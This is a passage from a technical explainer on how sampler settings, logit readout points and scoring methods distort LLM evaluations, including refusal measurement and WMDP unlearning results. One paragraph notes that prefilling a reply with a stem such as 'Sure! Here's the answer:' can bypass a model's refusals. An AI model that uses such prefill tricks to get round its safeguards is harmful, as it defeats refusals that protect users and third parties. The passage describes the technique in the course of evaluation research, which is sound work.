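Ignoring the whole file also discards any recommendation the evaluator wanted to keep. The operator could instead override only top-p and top-k, or the caller could send both in the request. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* explains that OpenAI's interface, which vLLM imitates, has no top-k setting, so callers using OpenAI's client library have to put top-k in a separate field called extra_body. Someone who had set temperature and top-p to 1.0 through the ordinary fields would still have had a top-k of 1.

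An evaluation run during those weeks could have produced badly wrong results without any error message. Suppose an evaluator used the new server to send each harmful prompt to Qwen2.5-VL 100 times at temperature 1. The 100 responses would have been nearly identical, so the behaviour rate for each prompt would have been close to either 0% or 100%. A confidence interval that assumed 100 independent draws would have been meaningless, because the evaluator had in effect collected one response per prompt. The same script run on version 0.7.3 would have sampled from the raw distribution.

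SorenNumind's method is a useful quick test for extreme truncation, because a model that stays coherent at temperature 10 is almost certainly running with it. The test doesn't detect milder truncation such as a top-k of 20, because picking almost evenly among 20 tokens at every step already produces nonsense. The developer who tried Qwen2.5-7B noticed nothing wrong, even though the values published for Qwen 2.5 include that top-k setting.

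### Why the same request can differ between a server and a script

ywang96's offline test worked normally for a reason that another developer, hmellor, worked out after the issue was closed. In an offline script, vLLM uses the generation config only if the caller passes no sampling parameters. A caller who wants to set any of them passes an object called SamplingParams, and this object replaces all the developer's values, including those the caller never mentioned. ywang96 had passed one containing only a temperature, which removed the top-k of 1.

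Furiosa documents the same difference between its server and its offline interface. The next table shows which sampler values take effect under Furiosa's rules if the generation config contains the Qwen 2.5 values of temperature 0.7, top-p 0.80 and top-k 20.

| What the caller sets | On the server | In an offline script |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.80, top-k 20 | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.80, top-k 20 |
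| Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.80, top-k 20 | Temperature 1.0, no truncation |

Setting only the temperature to 1.0 gives the raw distribution offline but not on the server. Offline, "Sure" opens about 30 of 1,000 responses. On the server, a top-p of 0.80 still applies, and every response opens with "I" because that token alone has a probability above 0.80. A methods section that reports only "temperature 1.0" would not distinguish the two cases. Setting the temperature offline also restores Furiosa's 16-token limit, unless the caller sets a length too.

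The opposite mistake is to lose recommended values by accident. vLLM's *Quickstart* says the developer's settings usually give the best results, but its sample script passes a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. Anyone who copies the script and substitutes another model gets those two values in place of the developer's. The older code example is safer because it gets the model's default parameters from vLLM, changes only the temperature, and passes the result back, which keeps the other recommended values.

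### When the file itself is doubtful

Following the generation config exactly gives the wrong settings if the file contains a mistake. Meta at one time shipped Llama 2 models with a generation config that set the temperature to 0.9 and top-p to 0.6, while the example scripts in its own repository used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. A user who noticed the difference, and who had found that a top-p of 0.6 made text repetitive, suggested that somebody had swapped the two numbers. This is plausible, particularly as Llama 3 uses a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, but Meta may have chosen the Llama 2 values deliberately.

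The two versions would give very different results in a safety test. In the earlier example, "I" leads to a harmful answer if the next token is "'d" rather than "can't", and "'d" has a raw probability of 0.3. Both versions leave "I" as the only possible first token. With temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, about 20% of responses are harmful, the same as with the earlier top-p of 0.95. With temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.6, none are harmful, because "can't" alone exceeds 0.6 and top-p removes "'d". By the formula above, "'d" would need a raw probability of more than 0.41 to be kept. If the numbers were swapped, the mistake made the model look safer to anyone who tested it with the generation config.

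Users also propose changes to these files after a release. *Update generation_config.json*, by the user chriswritescode, proposed an edit to stop Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 from looping when run with SGLang. The same user then closed the proposal, and it was not merged. The request makes sense because SGLang reads its defaults from the file, so a corrected file would reach every user who had not set their own values.

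A developer can therefore change how a model behaves for most of its users without changing the weights. Two evaluators who download the same model a month apart may get different defaults under the same model name. vLLM loads the default revision of the model repository unless the user selects an exact one. Furiosa copies the generation config when it converts a model for its chips, so a converted model keeps the old values even if the developer later corrects the original file.

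Engines also differ in which parts of the file they read. If a generation config sets do_sample to false, Modular's engine uses greedy decoding, but Furiosa's list of the entries it reads doesn't include do_sample. With a file containing only that setting, Modular would decode greedily and Furiosa would sample at a temperature of 1.0. Furiosa does read min-p from the file, while Modular's list of defaults doesn't include it. The description "We used the developer's generation config" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the engine.

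### What evaluation harnesses inherit

An evaluation harness is a program that runs a set of test prompts through a model and scores the results. Whether it uses the developer's sampler values depends mostly on how it calls the engine. A harness that sends requests to a vLLM or SGLang server gets the developer's default, if there is one, for each setting it leaves out. A harness that builds its own SamplingParams object for an offline run gets the engine's built-in value instead. If both harnesses set only a temperature of 0.7, they can still produce different behaviour rates for the same weights and prompts.

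Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully avoid the problem, because a repetition penalty also affects greedy decoding, and Modular and Furiosa read the penalty from the generation config. A harness that requests temperature 0 from such a server without also setting the penalty to 1 may be decoding greedily from modified logits.

*Mood Matters* describes its safety tests in enough detail for another team to repeat most of the procedure. It runs each model family in vLLM with the listed values, limits every response to 300 tokens, and reports which families received a system prompt. For its tests of general ability, it uses lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source tool, with a maximum length of 8,192 tokens. It reports the number of worked examples and the scoring rule for each of these benchmarks, but no temperature. One of them, GSM8K, is a set of mathematical word problems that the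 model has to answer in writing, so some sampler must have produced the answers.

The most reliable approach is to set every sampler value in each request, including those the evaluator wants switched off, and then check what the engine received. vLLM can log the parameters of each request, but this logging is off by default.

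## Where logits and log-probabilities are read in the inference pipeline

An evaluator who has confirmed every sampler setting still needs to know whether the engine reports probabilities from before or after the sampler applies those settings. For the same token in the same request, vLLM can report a probability of 0.90 or 1, depending on an option the operator sets at launch.

### Four readings of the same token

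An engine can report each token's logit or log-probability from before or after the sampler's changes. Raw logits are the network's unmodified scores, and raw log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of the probabilities computed from those scores. Processed logits are the scores after penalties, temperature and truncation, and processed log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the sampler draws from.

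vLLM has an option called --logprobs-mode with one value for each: raw_logits, raw_logprobs, processed_logits and processed_logprobs. The library that Hugging Face maintains, called transformers, has two options instead. With output_logits it returns unprocessed values under the name "logits", and with output_scores it returns processed values under the name "scores". Both come from before softmax, so a researcher who wants log-probabilities has to apply softmax and take the logarithm.

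The table shows all four readings for the earlier example. The raw probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the sampler applies temperature 0.6 and then top-p 0.95. The probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant, so the table assumes a logit of 6 for "Sorry".

| vLLM mode | transformers equivalent | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw_logits | logits | 8.71 | 6.00 | 5.31 | 4.21 |
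| raw_logprobs | log-softmax of logits | −0.11 | −2.81 | −3.51 | −4.61 |
| processed_logits | scores | 14.51 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| processed_logprobs | log-softmax of scores | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |

The 14.51 in the third row is 8.71 divided by 0.6. As in the earlier table, these settings remove every token except "I". By default, vLLM sets the logits of the removed tokens to minus infinity, which gives "I" a probability of 1 and a log-probability of 0.

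An evaluator with the full list of raw logits and the sampler settings can calculate any of the other rows. An evaluator with only the processed rows can't recover the raw logits, because minus infinity has replaced the original value for "Sure". Raw log-probabilities also omit the constant needed to recover the logits' actual values, and the repetition penalty depends on those values.

This loss of information is why output_logits was added to transformers. The note accompanying the code change, transformers' *ENH*, gives the example of a researcher who asks a yes/no question and wants the next-token probabilities of "yes" and "no". Processing can change those probabilities or remove one of the tokens.

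A single call can return both raw and processed logits, as in the sample code from the forum thread *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied*. The evaluator can compare them to check which settings were applied. If there are no penalties, dividing the raw logit of any token the sampler kept by its processed logit gives the temperature (here 8.71 / 14.51 = 0.6). Entries at minus infinity show which tokens the sampler removed, so an unrequested top-k of 1 would be obvious from the first token, where all entries but one would be minus infinity.

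### How vLLM's log-probabilities changed between V0 and V1

vLLM's developers rewrote much of the program in 2025 and call the old and new engines V0 and V1. These names are separate from the release numbers, and for a time one release contained both engines. According to a comment in vLLM's code, V0 calculated its log-probabilities from the logits it used for sampling, after penalties and temperature. V1 calculates them from the original logits by default.

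At temperature 0.6 without truncation, V0 would have returned a log-probability of −5.68 for "Sure", a probability of 0.0034. V1 returns −3.51, a probability of 0.03. An evaluator tracking this number through the upgrade would have seen the compliant opening become nine times as probable, although the weights, the sampler and the text users received had not changed.

The V1 default suits comparisons between two models' weights, but it doesn't measure how often users will see a given opening unless the sampler draws from the raw distribution.

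vLLM's V1 did not offer processed values at first, and an early edition of its guide listed them as still in progress. The first processed modes did not include every processing step. 22quinn (2025), in *[Sampler] Support returning final logprobs*, changed them to return the final values, after temperature, top-k and top-p, because reinforcement learning may need those. The developers merged this change on 21 August 2025, so the same option can return different numbers in releases from before and after that date. An evaluation report should therefore give the release as well as the mode.

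Current vLLM code still has an exception for processed values when every request in a batch uses greedy decoding. In that case, vLLM picks the tokens and takes the processed values before it reaches the temperature and truncation steps. The processed log-probability of "I" is then −0.11 instead of 0, even though greedy decoding picks "I" every time.

Raw values are also read before every other intervention, including bans on particular words, so if an operator bans "Sure", its raw log-probability is still −3.51. On Nvidia hardware, vLLM can use an optimised sampler called FlashInfer, but FlashInfer doesn't expose values from after truncation, so vLLM falls back on its standard sampler when the operator selects a processed mode.

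An evaluator who can't see the server's launch options can check whether it returns raw or processed log-probabilities by sending a request with temperature 1 and top-k 1. Only one token survives at each step, so processed log-probabilities are 0 for every generated token, while raw ones are negative wherever the model gave the token a probability below 1. The test doesn't work at temperature 0 because of the exception for greedy batches.

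### Averages that include minus infinity

Processed log-probabilities cause problems when an evaluation averages them over many prompts. If "Sure" has a processed log-probability of −3.51 on 99 prompts and the sampler removes it on the hundredth, its log-probability on that prompt is minus infinity, and so is the mean over all 100.

Replacing minus infinity with a large negative number makes the result depend on the number chosen. Using −100 gives a mean of −4.47, and using −9,999 gives −103.5. Leaving out the infinite values is worse if there are many of them. If "Sure" has a nonzero probability on only one prompt in ten, and that probability is 0.30, the mean over those cases is 0.30, but the sampler starts only 3% of responses across the ten prompts with "Sure".

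Converting each log-probability to a probability before averaging avoids the problem, since minus infinity becomes 0. The mean is then the share of responses that the sampler would start with "Sure" if each prompt were equally common. Averaging the log-probabilities instead gives the logarithm of the probabilities' geometric mean, which a few very low probabilities can greatly reduce even when every log-probability is finite.

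The same kind of error can occur with high-probability tokens. Researchers sometimes measure a model's confidence by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens in its response. If only two tokens are possible, then at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 the leading token gets a processed log-probability of exactly 0 whenever its raw probability is above about 0.85. Raw probabilities of 0.86 and 0.999 would therefore get the same score.

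Raw probabilities can understate how often a sampler produces a response. If every token in a 100-token response has a raw probability of 0.90 and top-p removes all the alternatives, the sampler produces that response every time, even though its raw probability is 0.90 to the power 100, or about 1 in 38,000.

### Scoring a text that the model did not write

Forced scoring feeds a fixed text to the model and adds up the log-probabilities it gives to each token, without generating anything. After the harmful request in the running example, "I" has a raw log-probability of −0.105, and "can't" has one of −0.357 (a probability of 0.7) when it follows "I". The log-probability of the opening "I can't" is the sum, −0.462, or a probability of 0.63. With temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, the sampler would produce that opening in about 80% of responses.

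The text to be scored is known in advance, so the network can process it in a single pass. The logits at each position predict the next token, which makes it easy to read the wrong row. *Custom Model Backend*, lm-evaluation-harness' guide to connecting new models, explains that the prediction for the first token of the scored text comes from the last token of the prompt. The program leaves the text's final token out of the input because nothing after it needs a prediction.

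In vLLM, a researcher can score existing text by putting it in the prompt and requesting prompt_logprobs, which returns a log-probability for each prompt token. The forum answer *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* lists scoring completions and comparing multiple-choice options among its uses. Engines normally use prefix caching to reuse earlier computation when two prompts start the same way, but vLLM ignores this cache for requests that need prompt log-probabilities, so scoring four answers to the same long question means processing the question four times.

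Each additional token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, so forced scoring favours short texts. Length normalisation divides the total by the number of tokens. Take a two-token compliant opening with log-probabilities of −3.5 and −0.1, and a 20-token refusal that averages −0.3 per token:

| Text | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening | 2 | −3.6 | −1.8 |
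| Refusal | 20 | −6.0 | −0.3 |

The compliant opening is about 11 times as probable as the refusal by total log-probability, but the refusal scores much higher by average log-probability per token. The total measures how often the model would produce exactly these words. It is a poor measure of how often the model refuses, because it covers only one of many possible refusals. The average does not correspond to a frequency, and it tends to be higher for long texts in which most tokens are easy to predict from the previous ones. A researcher who reports only one should say which, since the two can rank the same pair in opposite orders.

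Multiple-choice tests apply forced scoring to each answer option and take the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. Normalising scores by length makes no difference when the options are single-token letters, but it can change the chosen answer, and therefore the benchmark score, when they are full sentences of different lengths.

### First tokens and the difference between refusal and compliance

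A first-token readout requires the values of particular tokens, such as "Sorry", whether or not they are among the most probable. Engines usually return only the most probable tokens. vLLM returns at most 20 log-probabilities per position by default, according to an answer in the forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, although the operator can raise the limit. One workaround suggested there is to give any missing token a low value such as −100, but this brings back the averaging problem, this time with raw values. The log-probability of the last token on the list is a better bound, because a missing token can't be more probable than that one. vLLM's current code can also return log-probabilities for a list of chosen tokens, so no substitute value is needed.

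A researcher can use the difference between the logit of a refusal token and the logit of a compliance token instead of a probability. For "Sorry" and "Sure" this is 6.00 − 5.31 = 0.69, and its exponential is 2, so "Sorry" is twice as probable. The difference is the same whether it comes from raw logits or raw log-probabilities. When either side has several tokens, the researcher sums the probabilities on each side and takes the logarithm of their ratio. For "Sorry" against "Sure" and "Here" together, this gives ln(0.06 / 0.04) = 0.41.

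Temperature divides the refusal logit difference by T, so at 0.6 it rises from 0.69 to 1.16. Truncation can make the difference undefined or infinite. In the example, top-p sets both tokens' logits to minus infinity, and subtracting one from the other is undefined, which most software reports as "not a number". If top-p removes only the compliance token, the difference is plus infinity. The difference therefore has to be computed from raw values or from values changed only by temperature.

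The difference also ignores every token outside the two lists. It would still be 0.69 if "Sorry" and "Sure" had probabilities of 0.00006 and 0.00003. The log-odds in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* avoid this by comparing the refusal tokens with all other tokens, but the choice of refusal tokens then matters even more. All three rows below describe the same raw distribution.

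| Comparison | Value | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" against "Sure" | 0.69 | Refusal is somewhat more likely |
| "Sorry" against all other tokens | −2.75 | Refusal is unlikely |
| "I" and "Sorry" against all other tokens | 3.18 | Refusal is very likely |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from "I", which has 90% of the probability and can open either kind of answer. These readouts are more useful for comparing the same model before and after a change, with the token lists held fixed, than for estimating how often it refuses. Even then, the comparison is reliable only if the change doesn't affect the model's usual wording. If further training teaches a model to refuse with "Unfortunately" instead of "Sorry", all three values may fall while the refusal rate stays the same.

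### Scoring requests and generation requests in EleutherAI's harness

Whether sampler settings can affect a benchmark result depends on the kind of request behind it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, develops lm-evaluation-harness, the tool that *Mood Matters* used for its tests of general ability. lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* sets out the kinds of request it sends:

| Request | What the harness sends | What it gets back |
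|---|---|---|
| loglikelihood | A context and a continuation | The continuation's log-probability, and whether greedy decoding would produce it |
| loglikelihood_rolling | One text | The log-probability of the whole text |
| generate_until | A context and generation settings | Generated text |

Only generate_until requests accept settings such as temperature, maximum length and stop strings. A loglikelihood request contains only two pieces of text. Multiple-choice tasks send one loglikelihood request for each option.

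If an evaluator runs a set of benchmarks at temperature 1.0 and again at 0.6, the multiple-choice scores will be identical apart from small numerical differences, while the scores on written mathematics problems will probably change. The multiple-choice scores are computed from logits read before temperature is applied, so this result doesn't show that the model's knowledge is more robust to temperature than its mathematics.

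The yes-or-no value in each loglikelihood result shows whether greedy decoding would produce the scored text, but it doesn't describe any other sampler. In the running example, it is "yes" for "I can't", because both tokens rank first at their positions, and "no" for any text that opens with "Sure". The evaluator can therefore see how a greedy response would begin without generating one, provided no penalty changes the ranking.

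The sampler used for generation depends on the task's configuration and the evaluator's options, so a published method should report both rather than only naming the harness. In lm-evaluation-harness, for example, the reference page for the basic model class describes generate_until as generating greedily, but also lists temperature among the settings a request can carry.

The harness can also combine repeated runs of one prompt by keeping the first answer or taking a majority vote. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but not for measuring how often a behaviour occurs. If 20% of the responses to a harmful request are harmful, a majority vote over 100 responses will almost certainly record the prompt as safe.

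The harness applies a model's chat format only if the evaluator requests it. Without that format, the model receives the harmful request as plain text to continue rather than a message to answer, so the probability of "Sorry" as the next token is a poor measure of refusal.

### Training code that received raw values instead of processed ones

An evaluation that reads logits or log-probabilities at the wrong point can still produce plausible numbers, so the mistake is hard to notice. In reinforcement learning, the same kind of mistake can disrupt training, as a case from May 2026 shows. Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling responses, scoring them, and making the better ones more probable. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for this, which ServiceNow, a business software company, uses with vLLM. vLLM generates the responses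 and reports a log-probability for each token. A separate training program calculates its own log-probabilities for the same tokens and uses the ratio between the two sets of probabilities to set how far it adjusts the model's weights.

The ratio should be 1 right after sampling if both programs have identical weights. *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026), a Hugging Face article by Pardinas and Kamalloo, describes the ServiceNow team's move from the V0 engine in vLLM 0.8.5 to the V1 engine in vLLM 0.18.1. Soon after training began with V1, the reward, which measures the quality of sampled responses, and the clip rate diverged from the earlier run. The clip rate is the share of updates that the training program limits because the ratio is too far from 1.

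PipelineRL was written to use log-probabilities from the distribution the sampler draws from, but V1 was returning raw ones. If the sampler in the running example used temperature 0.6, the training program would calculate a probability of 0.985 for "I" and vLLM would report 0.90, a ratio of 1.09. For "Sure" the ratio would be 0.0034 / 0.03, or 0.11. These errors don't cancel out, because the sampler picks "I" far more often. Averaged over the tokens it picks, the training program's log-probabilities would be about 0.06 higher than vLLM's. This average is never negative, because it is the KL divergence of the sampler's distribution from the raw one.

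Setting the mode to processed_logprobs removed the mean offset, and the average ratio then stayed very close to 1. Training still didn't match the V0 run. Pardinas and Kamalloo found three further causes:

- The team had left prefix caching and asynchronous scheduling unset, so the new release's defaults applied. A cached prefix could contain results that the network had computed before the latest change to its weights.
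- V1 handled weight updates during generation differently. The team had to pause generation, load the new weights and resume without clearing the cache, as V0 had in effect done.
- The training program computed the network's last layer, which produces the logits, in 32-bit precision, and vLLM did not.

Numerical precision affects logit readouts. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 can only be multiples of 1/16. Rounding a logit in that range, such as 8.71, can move it by up to 0.03, which changes the token's odds by about 3%. An error of that size hardly matters for a behaviour rate estimated from 100 responses, but it is noticeable in a ratio that should equal 1.

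With all four changes, the V1 run closely followed the V0 run. The team first suspected the training objective and could have added a mathematical correction for the mismatch. Pardinas and Kamalloo argue against adding a correction before the engine's output is right, because it can compensate for a fault and make the fault harder to find.

Another team's upgrade shows that the readout point isn't always the cause of worse training results. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a user reported that rewards worsened after a vLLM upgrade in prime-rl, Prime Intellect's training software. The team had previously modified vLLM to report log-probabilities after applying temperature. The new release reported them after both temperature and truncation, but moving the readout back to before truncation made no apparent difference to the reward.

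## Answer-option scores compared with written answers

Multiple-choice tests usually count the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. When the options are lettered, the evaluator only has to compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. This always produces an answer, but a chat model may give a different one in its written reply.

### Why the top-ranked letter and the written answer can differ

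Suppose a chat model is given a four-option question, and its raw distribution for the first token is "Sure" 0.70, "I" 0.20, "C" 0.05, "A" 0.03, "B" 0.01 and "D" 0.01. Scoring the options selects C, the most probable letter. With greedy decoding, the reply opens with "Sure" and may continue "the answer is A". Sampling from the raw distribution would start a reply with one of the four letters only one time in ten, so the option score describes an uncommon kind of reply. If the evaluator renormalises over the four letters, C gets a probability of 0.5, and the result no longer shows that 90% of the probability was on other tokens.

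A chat model may also refuse to answer, or write out its working before it chooses. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "first-token misalignment" for cases where the most probable token is not an option letter, and "first-token misinterpretation" for cases where the token is a letter but isn't the model's answer, such as the "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

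### Two comparisons from 2024

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two answers differ in six chat models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three models from Mistral. Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and another 414 came from OpinionQA, which turns Pew Research Center surveys of public opinion into prompts. They presented each question ten times with the options in different orders, and generated the text with greedy decoding.

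They then worked out which option each written reply had chosen. For the survey questions, they labelled 2,070 replies by hand and used most of them to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a classifier. It was right on 99% of the held-out replies. A simple search for a capital letter followed by a full stop was right on only 55%, so a careless method of reading the text can introduce more error than it removes.

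On the survey questions, the highest-scoring option differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals were a major cause, with the smallest model refusing 51.4% of the time, but many mismatches occurred without a refusal. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models without removing it.

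Showing the models an example of the format often made the results worse. The example ended in "Answer: C", and for the largest Llama 2 model, C then had the highest option score about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked for a letter first. The options were shuffled, so answers based on a real opinion would not favour one letter so heavily. The written answers were spread more evenly across the letters.

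The results on MMLU were as follows:

| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two methods can have similar accuracy and still give different answers to many questions. For Mistral 7B v0.2, they disagree on about 102 questions in 1,000, but the totals differ by only four correct answers because most of the disagreements cancel out or involve two wrong answers. These disagreements are probably acceptable to an evaluator who wants a single benchmark score, but they aren't acceptable to one who wants to know which questions the model will answer correctly.

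The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, yet scoring the answer options still produced a letter for each one. Wang and colleagues also found that the mismatch rate between option scores and written answers fell as they raised the temperature, which changes only the written answers.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, added Google's Gemma-7b-Inst. This model scored 30.2% on MMLU when its answers were read from the first token, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 50.8% when they were read from its written text. For Mistral-7b-Inst the two figures were 53.2% and 53.6%. Gemma usually opened its reply with "Answer:" and gave the letter two tokens later, so the first token usually wasn't its answer. Reading the third token instead made its answers slightly more stable, but still less stable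 than those in the text.

The team measured stability by misspelling words in the question, swapping words and reordering the options. For the reordered options, they calculated the entropy of each model's answers, which is 0 if the answer never changes and rises as it varies. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for written answers, while Mistral's was 0.52 for both. Written answers were more robust mainly where they differed from the option scores. *Look at the Text* recommends checking the text whenever the mismatch rate is unknown.

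Text accuracy also varies slightly. The two papers give the same first-token accuracy for the smallest Llama 2 model but text accuracies of 41.0% and 43.1%.

### Do newer models still show the gap?

Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight models, most of them newer. As a simple fix, they started the reply with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then read the next token. A letter is the natural continuation of this kind of opening, called an answer stem. They also tried prompts that asked for a valid answer. The table gives four of their MMLU results.

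| Model | First token | With an instruction in the prompt | With an answer stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

Gemma-2-9B scores far lower than Llama-3.1-8B when only the first token is used, but higher when the stem is added. Qwen-2-7B's score hardly changes with the stem, presumably because the model already tends to begin its answers with a letter.

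In safety work, the stem can bypass a model's refusals. Attackers use the same technique, starting the model's reply with something like "Sure! Here's the answer:". A score taken after a stem may therefore reflect an answer to a question the model would normally refuse, so the stem is useful for finding out what a model knows but not for estimating what an ordinary user would receive.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a severe failure in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They quoted a reading-comprehension question in the prompt, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly if given only a short note about the passage. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable first token from Qwen3-4B was a letter, because the model began by answering the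 quoted question. The five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

Software that renormalises over the five numbers still reports a forecast. The researchers tested these forecasts with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). The AUC averaged 0.49 across three Qwen3 models. Adding an answer stem raised it to 0.62. Deleting the quoted question's instruction stopped the models from starting their answers with a letter.

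Guo and colleagues recommend recording the option mass, the total probability of the first tokens of all permitted answers. It is 0.10 in the "Sure" example above. An evaluator can calculate it without knowing the correct answers, and a value below one half is a warning that the model is likely to write something else.

Scores can still be useful when option mass is low. In another test, the researchers asked Qwen3 models whether their own answers were true. "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability below one in 10 million, but comparing the two still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on trivia questions. An evaluator has to check against known answers whether such improbable tokens carry information about what a model knows.

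When the three Qwen3 models answered reading questions directly, the highest-scoring letter matched the greedy written answer in every case where the researchers could identify a written answer. For these models, a mismatch depends more on the prompt than on any general tendency for scores and written answers to differ.

For a model that reasons before answering, the probability of a final answer such as C is

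P(C) = sum over all possible workings w of P(w) × P(C | w)

and the first token, which belongs to the working, reveals almost nothing about this sum. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which detects boilerplate responses from first-token log-probabilities, handles reasoning models by inserting an empty thinking block and reading the token after it. This worked very well for recognising the type of response. For a question that needs reasoning, however, it measures P(C | w) for an empty w, which may be a poor guide to the answer the model reaches after 2,000 tokens of working.

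*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows that the first token can matter little when a model writes out its working. The researchers forced models to start with each of their 20 most probable first tokens and then let them finish. On the mathematical word problems of GSM8K, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B solved nearly the same share of problems from its most probable first token (probability 0.995) as from its twentieth (about 3 in 10 million). Before chat training, the model's success rate fell from 70% with the most probable token to 55% with the twentieth.

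For some models, evaluators can only use written answers. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, could not obtain log-probabilities for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. None of these newer papers repeats the 2024 comparison on models that reason at length before answering, so they don't show how large the mismatch would be for such models.

### Where probabilities are the better evidence

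Hu and Levy (2023) reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, which compared two ways of testing a model's grammar and word knowledge. The direct way is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word. The other is to quote the same words in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, both would give the same probabilities.

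Across six models and four tasks, the direct method nearly always gave the best results, and the two methods agreed less as the prompts became more roundabout. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on a prompted test does not prove that it lacks the knowledge. They suggested an analogy with linguists' distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, and performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models, arguing that their behaviour directly reflects their competence.

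Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested three 7-billion-parameter models, each with and without instruction training, on their knowledge of everyday events. They used forced scoring to compare the log-probabilities of paired sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The plausible sentence had the higher log-probability in 71% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of sentences. When the researchers asked about plausibility in words, two of the three models did no better than chance with any prompt.

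Log-probabilities were reliable but not always the most accurate method, as results for the third model, Mistral, show. On the hardest set of pairs, its instruction-trained version was right 73% of the time by log-probability, 84% with one prompt, and 50%, the chance level, with another. People were right 95% of the time. Instruction training had lowered Mistral's log-probability score from 82% to 73%, partly because the trained models did worse on active-voice sentences.

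Results also depend on whether a researcher reads the probability of a single word or of the whole sentence. For example, a girl with "a little beak" is implausible unless an earlier sentence mentions that she dressed up as a canary. The models gave "beak" a higher probability after the canary sentence than after an irrelevant one in 90% to 99% of cases. They gave the whole target sentence a higher probability in only 76% to 84% of cases, because after an unexpected word they quickly adjusted their predictions for the rest of the sentence.

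These findings are compatible with the 2024 mismatch results because the studies compare different things. Hu and Levy also read the prompted answers from probabilities, for instance by comparing "1" with "2", and Kauf and colleagues did the same for most of their prompts, so neither paper mainly compares logits with generated text. Some of the poor prompted results may come from models that would have opened with a preamble, although Kauf and colleagues found the same pattern when models freely wrote a plausibility rating.

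Direct scoring tests encoded knowledge, the information that researchers can recover from a model's probabilities or internal activity. A written reply is an expressed answer, which also depends on how the model interprets the request, whether it refuses and how it words its reply. Option-letter scoring combines the two approaches by asking a question in words but reading only the first token. It can miss knowledge that direct scoring would find, or record an answer that the model would not write.

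Researchers still score answer options directly when the question suits it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories about an object's location by comparing the log-probabilities of words such as "box" and "basket", and added a prompted version for the instruction-trained models. *JET* (2026) keeps the multiple-choice format but scores the full text of each option, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model begins its answer with an option letter. Neither scoring method shows what the model would write on its own.

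### Hazardous knowledge after unlearning

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applies option scoring to dangerous knowledge. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has about 4,000 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them to cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, while leaving out the most sensitive details. The model's answer is the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest logit, so sampler settings don't affect it.

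The benchmark also tests unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The researchers' own method, CUT, is designed to make the network's internal activity on hazardous text resemble a novice's while leaving its activity on ordinary text unchanged. They applied it to two chat models.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
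| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
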